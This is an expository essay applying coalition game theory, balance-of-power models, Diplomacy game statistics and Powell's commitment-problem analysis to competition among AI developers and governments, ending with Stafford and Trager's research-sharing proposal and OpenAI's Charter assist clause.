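A coalition of two players with unequal power cannot last, because the stronger holds a majority of their combined power and eliminates the weaker. Only exactly equal power would prevent this, and Acemoglu and colleagues exclude such ties as too rare to matter.

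A coalition of three players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can last. No player has more than half of the total power of 12, so none can rule alone. Any two could eliminate the third, but then the stronger of the two would eliminate the weaker. The player with power 3 would therefore refuse to join either of the others against the third, and the player with power 4 would refuse to join the player with power 5. All three stay and split the prize in proportion to their power, getting 25%, 33% and 42%.

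With the same three players, the core is empty if any pair can split the winnings and trust each other to stick to the split. If breakaway groups can carry out only divisions that would last, the core contains exactly one division, 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12, and distrust within each pair protects the third player.

If D joins with a power of 10, it cannot rule alone, because the other three players, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, have 12 between them. D could ally with two of them, but it would outweigh even the strongest two (10 against 9). They foresee that D would be an unsafe partner and refuse. The three already form a self-enforcing coalition and can eliminate D, so the strongest player is shut out.

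If four players have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, players 4, 7 and 10 eliminate player 2 and share the prize, taking about 19%, 33% and 48% respectively. The three weakest players also have a majority of the power, but 2 and 4 would not trust 7, which is stronger than both of them combined. Player 10 is likewise too strong for 2 and 4 to trust, or for 2 and 7. Players 4 and 7 can trust it because their combined power is 11.

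Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a game in which randomly chosen players propose coalitions and the proposed members vote on them. Because the players look ahead and each elimination leaves them slightly worse off, they form the lasting coalition in one step instead of betraying one ally after another.

Raising the majority needed to eliminate a player can make some players less safe. Suppose players 3, 4 and 5 need 58% of the power instead of just over half. Players 3 and 4 have 58.3% of the total, so they can still eliminate player 5. But player 4 would then have only 57.1% of the remaining power and could no longer eliminate player 3. The two can now trust each other, so they eliminate player 5. Raising the threshold protects all three only once it reaches 75%, when even players 4 and 5 together fall short.

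### Coalitions of three, seven and fifteen

If rivals are nearly equal in power, so that any larger group outweighs any smaller one, self-enforcing coalitions can have 1, 3, 7, 15 members and so on, with each size twice the previous one plus one. A group of four cannot last, because three of its members can eliminate the fourth and then hold together. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. A group of seven can last because three of its members are not a majority, and any four, five or six that took over would then shrink to three themselves.

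When power is very unequal, a ruling coalition can have any number of members except two. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that three-man juntas should be more common than two-man ones.

Small changes in power make no difference to who rules, but under majority rule a self-enforcing coalition cannot gain or lose one member and remain self-enforcing. Suppose a coalition has three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5. If the member with 5 leaves, the member with 4 eliminates the member with 3. If someone with a power of 1 joins, the original three have a majority and can remove the newcomer. Merging two separate self-enforcing coalitions doesn't produce a self-enforcing one either, because the stronger can throw the other out.

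A newcomer with a power of 4.5 can replace a member with a power of 5, even though nothing about that member has changed. The new coalition of 3, 4 and 4.5 has a majority, holds together and has less total power than the original coalition of 3, 4 and 5.

### Why a player might give up strength

More power can leave a player worse off in this model. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of five players with powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21. The players with powers of 2, 20 and 21 rule together. If the strongest player grows from 21 to 40, it becomes more powerful than its two partners combined, and the players with powers of 10, 15 and 20 rule instead.

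A strong player may therefore want to give up some of its power. In the earlier example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, D would have to give up a lot. If D cut its power to 6, it would no longer threaten to dominate two partners, but the players with 3 and 4 would still prefer to rule with the player with 5, because they would get larger shares. If D cut its power to 4.5, it would replace the player with 5 and get 39% of the prize instead of nothing. That player could respond by cutting its own power below 4.5, which might start a race to disarm.

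All this assumes that the others can see that the guns are gone and that D cannot easily get them back. Players can also hand power to each other. If everyone currently rules together, the members of the smallest winning coalition can redistribute their power so that their coalition holds without the rest. Every member gains if the coalition has at least three members.

### Balance-of-power theories

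In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, a loser's power disappears, but in wars between states, the winners often grow stronger by taking the loser's land, people and factories.

In Niou and Ordeshook's model in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), each state wants as much as possible of a single resource, which also determines who wins wars, and no outside authority enforces agreements. Niou and Ordeshook conclude that competition alone can keep every state independent in at least one such world. A draft of the paper, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), compares that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

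Their earlier book with Gregory Rose, *The Balance of Power* (1989), predicts that *essential* states survive and others do not. A state is essential if it belongs to some winning coalition that would no longer win if any member left. With powers of 1, 5, 5 and 5, the smallest state is inessential, because any two of the others can win without it and it cannot win with only one of them. If one state has more than half of all resources, every other state is inessential.

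In both four-player examples, every player is essential. The strongest can win with any one of the others, and the other three can win together, so all four should survive.

| Powers | Smallest winning coalition (Riker) | Ruling coalition (Acemoglu and colleagues) | Survivors (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | All |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | All |
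| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 2, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | All |

A threatened state can save itself by giving resources to one of its attackers. Suppose that in the second example, states 4 and 10 are about to attack state 3. State 3 can give one unit to state 10, raising state 10's holdings to 11, exactly half of the total. The others cannot defeat a state with half of the total, but they also cannot let it gain more, because it could then defeat them all. State 4 therefore has to stop helping state 10, and both 4 and 5 now have a reason to defend state 3, which survives with two units instead of none.

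Wagner's model of the same problem ends differently. Attackers absorb a victim's resources over time, and one may meet resistance while the other grows unopposed. The attacker that is falling behind may then switch sides and save the victim, for fear that its ally will become too strong. Wagner notes that a transfer of resources that brings one attacker up to half the total works only if it is complete before the other attacker can respond. Given time, the other attacker would rather join the victim.

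Systems of two to five states can be stable in this model, and three-state systems are in one sense the most stable. Conflict of interest helps stability, because a state that loses whatever its ally gains has to watch that ally closely. The more stable peaceful distributions of power are unequal. Wagner also finds that the system may become less stable if states get better at making binding agreements.

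The disagreement in the table comes largely from different assumptions about what happens to the loser's power. If four states have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, state 10 would gain a majority by absorbing state 2, so states 4 and 7 should protect state 2. If state 2's power simply disappears, states 4 and 7 together still outweigh state 10, so they don't have that reason to help.

### Can AI developers eliminate each other?

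An AI company can hurt a rival by cutting prices, hiring away its researchers or refusing to sell it computing power, as SpaceXAI could do to Anthropic. None of these actions eliminates a rival in the sense these models use. Anthropic has other suppliers, the staff of a failed company can start another, and nobody can recall an AI model whose weights are public. American competition law also forbids many agreements between competitors to shut out a third. Until one company has a decisive lead, companies are more likely to weaken each other than to remove each other permanently.

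When a developer does fail, its chips and researchers will probably go to other developers, so the balance-of-power models fit better than the model in which a loser's power vanishes. Rivals would have reason to keep a struggling developer in business if the market leader were its most likely buyer.

A fight between companies may destroy too little to deter two of them from ganging up on the weakest. They could take its customers while most of the prize survived, which puts *k* far below the one-third needed for equal sharing. A war between nuclear-armed states could destroy far more than a third. Weak companies would get similar protection only if ganging up on a rival made a disaster much more likely, and the companies believed it did.

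Suppose the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin is applied to four similar developers with invented powers of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The three followers would shut out the leader. The weakest of them would get 26% of the prize, compared with 18% if all four shared it. If the leader's power grew, it would remain shut out until it passed 19, the total of the other three, and then it would rule alone. The leader therefore has a reason to hide its progress, and the followers have a reason to act early. It is less clear how the followers would act in practice. They cannot simply vote the leader out, but they might pool their computing power or lobby for rules that apply only to the largest developer.

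### Power that does not stay fixed

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that power stays fixed, but the ranking of AI developers can change within months. Equal growth rates for all developers would not affect the model's results, because only relative power matters. But in the coalition of developers with power 3, 4 and 5, the strongest would outweigh the other two combined if its power grew by just over 40% relative to theirs.

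If power is proportional to capability, the six-month lead in the earlier example gives about that much when capability doubles every 12 months. If capability doubles every three months, a six-week lead is enough. An ordinary delay at one company that a coalition could survive in 2024 might therefore break it up when AI does most of the research. This calculation is rough, because power also depends on money, chips and political support, which may grow more slowly than capability.

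### Suppliers, newcomers and governments

The model also assumes that no new players enter, but new AI developers keep appearing. Three developers that share power would have reason to fear a fourth of middling strength, which could replace the strongest of them in the coalition. They might favour licensing rules that keep newcomers out, perhaps describing them as safety measures.

A chip supplier could matter more than another developer. If every coalition needs the same chipmaker to win, that chipmaker is in the position of party A under the 80% rule, and a stable division could give it most of the prize. Its position would weaken once a second supplier could do the same job.

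In the model, a government that can overrule all the companies in its territory would rule alone. Between governments, a small third party could hold a coalition together. Suppose two governments have powers of 40 and 38, again invented figures. On their own, they cannot form a lasting coalition, because the stronger would eliminate the weaker. Adding a third party with a power of only 3 makes the coalition self-enforcing. The third party could help either government remove the other, but the survivor would then eliminate it, so it refuses. This is not a literal forecast for the United States and China, because neither can eliminate the other just by being slightly stronger, and a third country might have little say in their dealings.

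A government can also enforce agreements between companies, so that they can rely on each other's promises. This would help three developers keep a common agreement, but it would equally help two of them keep an agreement against the third. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if players can form permanent parties before the contest starts, the smallest winning coalition forms one and rules, much as Riker predicted. Players 3 and 4, who could not trust each other as allies, can merge into one player with power 7 and eliminate player 5.

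A government that wanted all three to keep a share would therefore have to enforce the common agreement and block mergers or pacts between any two of them. American competition authorities can already block such deals, at least for companies under their jurisdiction.

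## Why many games of Diplomacy end in a draw

Mathematical models show which coalitions ought to hold among players who calculate perfectly. Games of Diplomacy show what real people do. In this board game, rivals either fight until one wins or agree to share the victory. Hobbyists have recorded the results of well over 100,000 games.

### How the game works

Seven players each run a great power in Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and each supports one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three, which leaves 12 unowned. The first player to control 18 wins alone. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), all the players who still have centres can also agree to end the game in a draw, which they share equally however many centres each has. The playing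 site Backstabbr's *How To Play* page calls this a "shared victory".

All units are equally strong, so a player can take a defended province only by attacking it with more units than are defending it. Players can support each other's units. They negotiate before each turn, in private if they like, then write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. No promise is binding. Nothing is random after the players have drawn their countries.

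In *The Invention of Diplomacy* (1974), the game's inventor, Allan Calhamer, traces the idea for the game to a magazine article he read in 1945. It argued that several great powers of roughly equal strength would keep the peace, because the rest could unite against any aggressor. He had also noticed that the card game Hearts was best when everyone cooperated against the leader, and that people who played for second place spoiled it. He let players break their promises because that was realistic, and because enforcing alliances would have meant adding contract law to the rules.

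Seven equally good players could agree on a draw in the first year. Each would get a seventh of a victory, which is worth the same on average as a one-in-seven chance of winning. A cautious player should prefer the certain seventh, according to *A Myth Defended*, an article by a Diplomacy player. But Matthew Self's *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy* found only two seven-way draws among 635 games finished by 1995. Players lose nothing but time by fighting, and most of them joined the game because they wanted to fight.

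### Stalemate lines

Most draws come later, when one player is close to winning and the others can stop them. The others can do this because the map allows *stalemate lines*. A stalemate line is an arrangement of units that no combination of attacks from the other side can break, and that protects enough centres to support the units that form it.

Agar's *The Curse of Stalemate Lines* describes a stalemate line that 13 units can hold. Seven of them hold the stretch from St Petersburg to Munich. Munich borders seven provinces, but enemy armies can reach only three of those, so an army there is safe if two neighbouring armies support it. The other six units hold Marseilles, Spain and the Atlantic. The enemy cannot go around the line, because its ends rest on the edges of the map and its middle on Switzerland, which no unit may enter. The line protects 17 centres, which can support 17 units,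 four more than the defenders need. An enemy who holds everything else has only 17 centres, one short of a win.

The most important stalemate line splits the board into 17 northern and western centres and 17 southern and eastern ones. A winner has to take at least one centre from the far side. In *The Great Stalemate Line*, Asal counted 1,840 sole victories, and in 34% of them the winner held all 17 centres on one side.

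In Diplomacy, half the board can hold out against the other half indefinitely, whereas in the coalition models any majority could eliminate any minority. A Diplomacy player's share can therefore be safe even if the player trusts no one. Agar considers this a flaw in the game's design, and thinks one could make a strong case that a well-played game should never produce a winner.

A leader can win without eliminating every other power. Josh Burton, in *The Statistician*, found that Germany won 8.0% of all games but 12.6% of those in which Turkey survived. Turkey is too far away to threaten Germany, but it distracts neighbours who might otherwise help block Germany. Powers on the same side of the main line mostly lower each other's chances of winning by surviving. England, for example, rarely wins unless France and Germany have been eliminated.

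### How often one player wins

About half of recorded games end with a sole winner. Burton found a sole winner in 52.1% of 10,953 games, and Self in almost exactly half of his 635. In *And the Winner Is…*, Clark (1990) counted 148 sole victories in 300 postal games. The share was lower in *No Press Diplomacy*, for which Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) assembled 156,468 games to train an AI player; 39.9% of those games had a sole winner. In *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?*, a 2021 forum discussion, a user of the playing site webDiplomacy reported a higher share, about 59% of 37,831 games.

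Players seem to be better at stopping a leader when they can talk to each other. In Burton's data, 58.8% of games had a single winner when players could communicate only through their moves, compared with 46.7% when they could negotiate freely. This is probably because a stalemate line needs several players to put the right units in the right places on the same turn. Talking could also help the leader, since a good liar can keep the others apart, but this effect seems to be smaller.

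Draws may depend more on the players' skill than on their negotiations. Richard Hucknall argues in *A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw* that a game would end in a three- or four-way draw if all seven players never missed a turn and always pursued the best result still open to them. He admits he cannot prove this, but says that late in each game he won, the other players could have held him to a draw. In his experience, players often fail to force a draw because one of them will not forgive an earlier betrayal, sometimes from a different game.

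### Why two players seldom share

Two-way draws are much less common than three-way draws. Self found this in his 635 games, and Clark's postal games included 43 two-way draws, 84 three-way, 22 four-way and three five-way.

Self argues that greed makes a two-way draw hard to keep. If two players have divided the board evenly, each has 17 centres and needs only one more to win. Either could win outright with one successful surprise attack, and both know it. They can draw safely only if both have reached a stalemate line, or if each trusts the other not to attack. With three survivors, a player who attacks one partner usually has to worry about the other. A similar fear of being eliminated next holds the coalition of three together in the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, where no pair with unequal power can last.

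Geography explains only some two-way draws. Asal found that 49 of 158 two-way draws, or 31%, ended with the players on opposite sides of the main stalemate line. The most common pair in Self's list is England and France, who shared 17 two-way draws although they start on the same side of the line. England and Turkey, at opposite corners of the map, shared only eight. Some of these pairs presumably trusted each other. Asal writes that players who have worked well together sometimes agree to a draw instead of fighting a final battle, to avoid bad feeling.

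### What losing is worth

Tournaments and websites have tried different rules for turning results into points, so we can see what happens when defeat is penalized less.

webDiplomacy used to offer a rule that paid players for each centre they held at the end, even if somebody else won. Under another of its rules, a sole winner takes all the points staked on the game, and the survivors of a draw split them equally. In *How often do games draw?*, a discussion on the site's forum in 2020, a user counted how often one player won under each rule. High-stakes games, in which each player bet more than 100 points, served as a rough way of picking out the experienced players.

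| Share of games with a sole winner | Losers keep points for their centres | Winner takes all, draws split equally |
|---|---|---|
| All games with talking | 63.5% of 27,084 | 42.2% of 12,725 |
| High-stakes games with talking | 60.6% of 406 | 20.3% of 281 |
| All games without talking | 69% | 44% |
| High-stakes games without talking | 75% of 67 | 32% |

The gap between the rules is about 21 percentage points among all games with talking, and about 40 among high-stakes games. Experienced players blocked leaders better only where losers got nothing. If they were simply more skilled at blocking, they should have blocked better under both rules.

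Many games of Diplomacy end in a draw because losers get nothing, so a player who cannot win has reason to try to block the leader, however small the chance of success. This would change if losers kept a share of the prize for each centre. Calhamer's *Objectives Other Than Winning* (1974) describes a game with three players left, holding 17, 11 and 6 centres. The second player could have given the leader a centre and finished a secure second, at 18, 10 and 6. Under the sharing rule, second place would have been worth 10/34, or 29% of the prize, and an equal three-way draw 33%. If a failed attempt to block the leader would have left the second player with only 5 centres, or 15%, blocking would have been worthwhile only with a better than 79% chance of success.

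In the real game, the second player cared only about winning or drawing. The third player would have been happy to come second, but could not attack the second without letting the leader win. The two joined forces and got a draw.

The leader needs to win over only one rival, and would naturally choose the most dangerous. *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum*, a Finnish player's blog post, points out that a leader can promise this rival second place and will keep the promise, because it takes nothing away from his own victory. This makes the promise reliable, unlike most promises in Diplomacy, which somebody will later gain by breaking.

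The smallest partner also needs a reason to hold out for a draw. Under *sum-of-squares* scoring, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) explains, a player's share of a draw is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all players. With 17, 11 and 6 centres, the shares would be 65%, 27% and 8%. The weakest player gets so little that it might as well let whichever rival it prefers win. In webDiplomacy games played without talking, 50.1% ended with a single winner under this rule, compared with 44% when draws were split equally. Calhamer favoured equal shares partly to give weak players a reason to hold out. If the smallest power gives up, the leader may profit from its collapse and the larger partners may lose their draw too.

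He also saw a risk in making draws too valuable. Three or four players might then ignore the chance of winning and work together from the start to eliminate everybody else.

### How far to trust the numbers

Players were not randomly assigned to scoring rules, so those who dislike draws may have chosen the rule that awarded points for centres, and they might have played for sole victory under any rule. Skill also varies widely, and many beginners abandon their games, which makes it easier for neighbours to take their centres. A high bet is only a rough sign of experience.

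Among games that allowed talking and let losers keep points, the share with a sole winner also fell over time, from about 70% in the earlier half to about 50% in the later half. That drop is almost as large as the overall gap between the two rules, so some of the gap may be due to when people played. The counts come from volunteers, and the user who compiled the 37,831 games warned that some of his spreadsheets contained mistakes.

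The scoring figures also cast some doubt on Burton's comparison of games with and without talking. When the scoring gave a sole winner everything, the two kinds of game differed by only 2 percentage points across all webDiplomacy games (42% against 44%). Among high-stakes games they differed by 12 points, about as much as in Burton's data. Perhaps only experienced players know what to say to each other, or perhaps Burton's two groups of players differed in other ways.

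The effect of scoring on draws is better supported than the exact percentages. It appears in all four rows of the table, and players had described how it works decades before anyone counted the games.

### Cutting a partner out of a draw

Four players who could draw at once may be tempted to eliminate one of their number first. Each survivor's share would rise from a quarter to a third. While they fight, however, the leader may break through and win. If *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and failure means that the leader wins, it pays only if

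*p* × 1/3 > 1/4

so *p* must be greater than 75%. Going from five players to four requires more than 80%, and going from three to two only 67%. The smaller a draw already is, the more tempting it becomes to make it smaller still.

An attempt can also fail harmlessly, leaving all four players where they were. The attempt is then worthwhile for the attackers only if success is more than three times as likely as a victory for the leader. A player in the webDiplomacy discussion makes the same calculation by counting the guesses the leader must get right. If the leader needs two correct guesses, with even odds each time, he wins a quarter of the time and the attackers break even. If he needs three, the attackers should go ahead. The player advises against ever trying it in games without talking, because the attackers cannot coordinate and the leader usually needs only one or two correct guesses.

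Softening defeat also makes this kind of betrayal more attractive. If an attacker would keep 15% of the prize after the leader wins, trying to cut four players to three needs only a 55% chance of success to be worthwhile. A larger payoff for losers therefore weakens a block by making its members less willing to fight the leader and more willing to risk attacking each other.

A weak player can protect itself by being hard to replace. Diplomacy Digest (1978) advised minor powers to occupy a centre that the stalemate line needs. A player with two centres at a critical point may therefore be safer than one with five that the others could defend without its help.

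Having fewer players left does not seem to bring a sole victory any closer. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, nopunin10did (2019) analysed 179 games and found no link between the number of powers eliminated and whether somebody won alone. Sole victory went with a concentration of centres in one player's hands. (That is partly true by definition, since a winner has at least 18.)

### When the best shot dies first

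Game theorists have studied a simpler contest in which being the strongest can be a handicap. In a three-way duel, or *truel*, three people with guns try to be the last one alive. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* describes a version in which A always hits, B hits 80% of the time and C hits 50%. At each step, a randomly selected survivor chooses a target and shoots.

If everybody chose targets at random, A would survive 43% of the time, B 35% and C 22%. But it is better to shoot at the more dangerous opponent, because anyone who survives will have to face whoever is left. B and C therefore aim at A, and A aims at B. A is now the first to die 57% of the time, and C, the worst shot, has the best chance of survival at 36%, compared with 35% for B and 29% for A.

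B and C form a block against the leader just by each looking after themselves, without needing to talk, trust each other or divide any spoils. The result depends on how accurate the players are, though. Across all combinations of accuracy in which A always hits, A is the favourite more often than either B or C. The result also depends on what happens to the losers. In a variant where players convert opponents to an opinion instead of shooting them, the strongest becomes the favourite again, with a 38.6% chance of winning, because everyone it defeats joins its side. AI developers are closer to this variant if the winner absorbs a failed rival.

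In a three-way duel, or truel, all three players could put down their guns if they cared only about staying alive. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) assumes that each player wants above all to survive but would also like as few opponents as possible to survive. If all three are perfect shots, holding fire is never an equilibrium, because somebody can always gain by shooting.

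An enforceable agreement can make restraint stable among three players if they all fire at the same time. Two players who plan to break the agreement together cannot be sure that both will survive, because the third may shoot one of them at the same moment. If the players instead fire one after another in a single round, restraint is not stable even with an enforceable agreement, because the first shooter can kill one opponent before that opponent can shoot back, and the other opponent is willing to go along.

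### A game with no way to share

*So Long Sucker* (Hausner, Nash, Shapley and Shubik, 1964) describes a parlour game, designed in the 1950s, that cannot end in a draw. (Nash also proposed the bargaining rule.) Each of the four players starts with seven chips of their own colour. They take turns adding a chip to a pile or starting a new pile. When two chips of the same colour land on a pile one after the other, the owner of that colour captures the pile, discards one chip from it and keeps the rest.

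Players hold captured chips as prisoners and can give them away at any time. A player who has to move but has no chips is out unless another player gives them a prisoner. The last survivor wins, even with no chips left. Players may make any agreement at the table, but there is no penalty for breaking one.

In the four-player game So Long Sucker, a player needs help from others to win but can offer them only a promise in return. Everyone knows from the start that breaking the promise will usually become advantageous at some point. Even the most loyal pair of allies must turn on each other once the other two players are out. Promises in Diplomacy are also unenforceable, but its players can agree to a draw before the last betrayal, and they do so in about half of games.

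### From the board to real rivals

A loser's payoff should have a similar effect in AI, because the effect depends on what people expect to keep, not on the details of the Diplomacy map. A developer that expected to prosper as the winner's supplier or licensee would have less reason to help stop it. SpaceXAI, which rents computing power to Anthropic, is to some extent in this position while the contract lasts. A leading developer could promise to share its gains, which might make its rivals less desperate to race. But if it made the promise only to its strongest rival, it could break up a coalition that might have held it back.

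Stalemate lines are harder to find outside the game. A nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack comes close, because it lets a weaker state deter a stronger one. A company has nothing similar, though courts and competition law protect it from some kinds of attack. A stalemate line in Diplomacy also lasts from year to year because the map never changes and units never improve, whereas AI could make a real defence obsolete in months.

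Diplomacy players can count everyone's supply centres, yet Calhamer complains that they almost always unite against the leader too late. AI developers cannot see their rivals' unreleased models, so they would probably unite even later.

But the game leaves out one of the best reasons to share power, the risk that fighting will ruin everyone, because no war in Diplomacy can destroy Europe. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which adapts the game to test cooperation among language models, points out that the usual scoring rules only divide a fixed prize, so one player's gain is always another's loss. Rivals who believed that racing might ruin them all would have more to gain from a draw than any Diplomacy player does.

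Two Diplomacy players with 17 centres each can agree to a draw, which ends the game and any chance of taking the eighteenth centre needed to win. Governments and companies that agree to share power still have to coexist after they sign, and either may get another chance at dominance the following year.

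## How shifts in power break agreements, and which contracts help

The lottery among three gamblers had a commitment problem because the losers could break the deal once they knew the result. A settlement has the same problem if one party will grow much stronger after signing it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains several kinds of war this way and shows how large and how sudden a change in strength must be before a party that is losing ground prefers to fight at once.

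### Fighting before it is too late

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, of which 10 arrives this year and 90 in later years. A would have a 60% chance of winning a fight this year, but only a 30% chance from next year on. A fight destroys a tenth of whatever is left of the prize, and the winner takes the rest.

If they fight now, A can expect 60% of 90, or 54, and B can expect 36. Both would prefer a lasting deal that gave A 59 and B 41. But next year B could expect 70% of 81, or 56.7, from a fight, so it will accept no less than that out of the remaining 90. That leaves at most 33.3 for A. Even if B lets A have all 10 of this year's prize, A gets at most 43.3, which is less than the 54 it can expect from fighting now. A therefore attacks, even though both sides know the odds exactly.

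B would promise A a larger share of the later prize, but A cannot rely on that promise even if B means it, because B will be able to take the extra share back. Political scientists call the resulting fight *preventive* because A is reacting to what B will be able to do rather than to anything B has done.

Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with the bargaining surplus. Let *V* be the value of the whole prize, and let *F*A and *F*B be what A and B can expect from fighting now. If waiting would raise B's expectation to *F*B′, A prefers to fight when

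*F*B′ − *F*B > *V* − *F*A − *F*B

In the example, the shift is 20.7, because B's expectation rises from 36 to 56.7. The surplus is only 10.

### Why speed matters

Peace can survive the same shift in power if the shift is slow. Suppose A's chance of winning falls to 30% over three years, in steps of 10 percentage points, and the prize yields 10 in each of those years and a total of 70 afterwards. While B is still weak, it can let A have nearly everything the prize yields. A could then get up to 55.9 in total, slightly more than it expects from fighting. To keep A from fighting, B has to give up at least 28.1 of the first 30.

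| A's chance of winning a fight | Most A can get from peace | What A expects from fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 60% this year, then 30% | 43.3 | 54 |
| 60%, 50% and 40% in the first three years, then 30% | 55.9 | 54 |
| 60% this year, then 45% | 55.5 | 54 |

Peace is also possible when the shift is smaller, as in the last row. B would therefore gain by limiting its own rise. If B could credibly hold A's later chance of winning at 45%, it could keep up to 46 of the prize, compared with 36 from fighting.

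When the parties are very patient, one year's payment matters little compared with everything that comes later. Powell shows that in this case, a sudden, one-time drop of Δ in the declining side's chance of winning leads to a fight if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 10% of the prize, a drop of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause a fight.

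### A developer whose AI speeds up its own research

An AI developer whose models are about to take over much of its research is in B's position. In the earlier example, a six-month lead grew from a 1.4-fold to a fourfold advantage in capability as the doubling time fell from 12 months to three. If two developers' chances of winning are proportional to their capabilities, the leader's chance rises from 59% to 80%, although the follower is still six months behind. Powell's formula for patient parties implies that the follower would rather fight before the acceleration than after it, unless fighting would destroy at least 18% of the prize.

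A company would fight a rival by commercial and political means, such as buying up scarce chips, while a state could block exports or sabotage data centres. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. A company has fewer ways to stop a rival than those governments had, so it may respond to a coming shift in power by racing harder, which adds to the danger without preventing the shift.

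The leader can also be the party losing ground. If rivals usually copy its results within months, its advantage will never be greater than it is today. The followers could promise not to exploit their position once they catch up, but they cannot bind themselves to that promise any better than B can. The leader therefore has a reason to use its advantage while it lasts, for instance by locking up customers and computing power.

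Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. One is when attacking first brings an advantage. A party that chooses to talk then gives the other side the chance to strike, which shifts power to that side. If attacking raises a side's chance of winning by *f* and being attacked lowers it by *f*, patient parties cannot avoid a fight once 2*f*(1 − *d*) exceeds *d*, the fraction that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 10%, an *f* of about 6 percentage points is enough.

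A concession can also shift power itself. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever gained the territory would also become harder to fight. Gradual concessions need not cause a war if each one changes the odds only slightly. War can result when a small concession makes the odds jump, as handing over a mountain pass might. In Powell's modified version of the model, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) for this to happen, again about 11 points with 10% destruction. Computing power could have such a threshold. A government that lets a rival buy more chips might not mind the next 10,000, unless those chips would allow the rival's AI to carry out research on its own.

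Better information does not solve any of this. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. That doesn't fit models that attribute war to misjudged strength, in which a fully informed party always prefers buying off its opponent to fighting it. If developers could inspect each other's unreleased AI systems, a follower might likewise become more willing to act on learning that it had six months left to do so.

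### Sharing technology instead of money

A leader could try paying its rival to stop racing. If it pays all at once, the rival can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, the leader has no reason to keep paying once it is too far ahead for the rival to catch up, and a rival that foresees this will refuse the deal.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader share research instead. The laggard stops working on the most dangerous technology, and in return the leader keeps supplying other discoveries, which gives up part of its advantage from the start. These discoveries keep the laggard's knowledge up to date, so it can enforce the agreement itself by resuming the race if the leader stops sharing.

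In the model, two states do research with uncertain results and build up knowledge over time. New technologies may cause accidents that hurt both. The first state to build a transformative AI, one that can change the balance of power, gains a great deal at the other's expense. Sharing knowledge avoids duplicate work, and the laggard does not repeat the leader's mistakes because the leader passes on only what it has already tested.

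When the rewards for coming first are high, the leader and the laggard will make a deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the prize is worth 100, and racing carries a 10% risk of ruin for both. The leader can offer a package of research that is worth 20 to the laggard and reduces the leader's own payoff by 20. If the laggard has a chance *q* of winning a race that doesn't end in ruin, it expects 90*q* from racing. It therefore accepts only if *q* is below 22%, which rules out a laggard that is close behind. The leader expects 90(1 − *q*) from racing and 80 from the deal, so it offers the package only if *q* is above 11%, which rules out a laggard that is far behind.

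These limits would disappear if the leader could adjust the package exactly to the laggard's chances, but research is harder to divide than money. In the full model, the outcome also depends on the value of everyday AI advances. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind may agree not to compete. If they are worth more and the stakes are high, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal.

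Stafford and Trager's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was important in persuading Egypt and Ukraine, among others, but they acknowledge that alliances also played a part and that critics blame the help for spreading weapons technology.

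Stafford and Trager suggest two ways to measure what the leader owes. It could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A schedule that works now could fail after research speeds up. If the leader shares everything more than six months old, the same acceleration would cut a laggard relying on that research from about 71% of the leader's capability to 25%. To keep the laggard at 71%, the leader would then have to share its research within six weeks.

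Stafford and Trager find that such pacts can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. A leader that hides a discovery usually has to forgo selling it, which makes concealment expensive. It might still give up those sales if the hidden research brought it close to a decisive lead. Once it has such a lead, the laggard can no longer deter it by threatening to resume racing, and nothing else in the pact protects the laggard.

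### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI would work out the details in a separate agreement for each case.

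Under this *assist clause*, the follower makes the main sacrifice. It stops when it has the most to lose by stopping, and the leader owes it nothing unless they agree on terms. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and like-minded enough. It could hardly apply the clause to the rivals it has most reason to fear, those whose motives it distrusts.

The promise is still formally in force. In 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog group, reports that these agreements require OpenAI to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The group's comparison of OpenAI's old and new structures lists the assist clause among the commitments that survived. The attorneys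 general oversee compliance, so they may be able to enforce the clause, but a rival developer could not easily sue over it.

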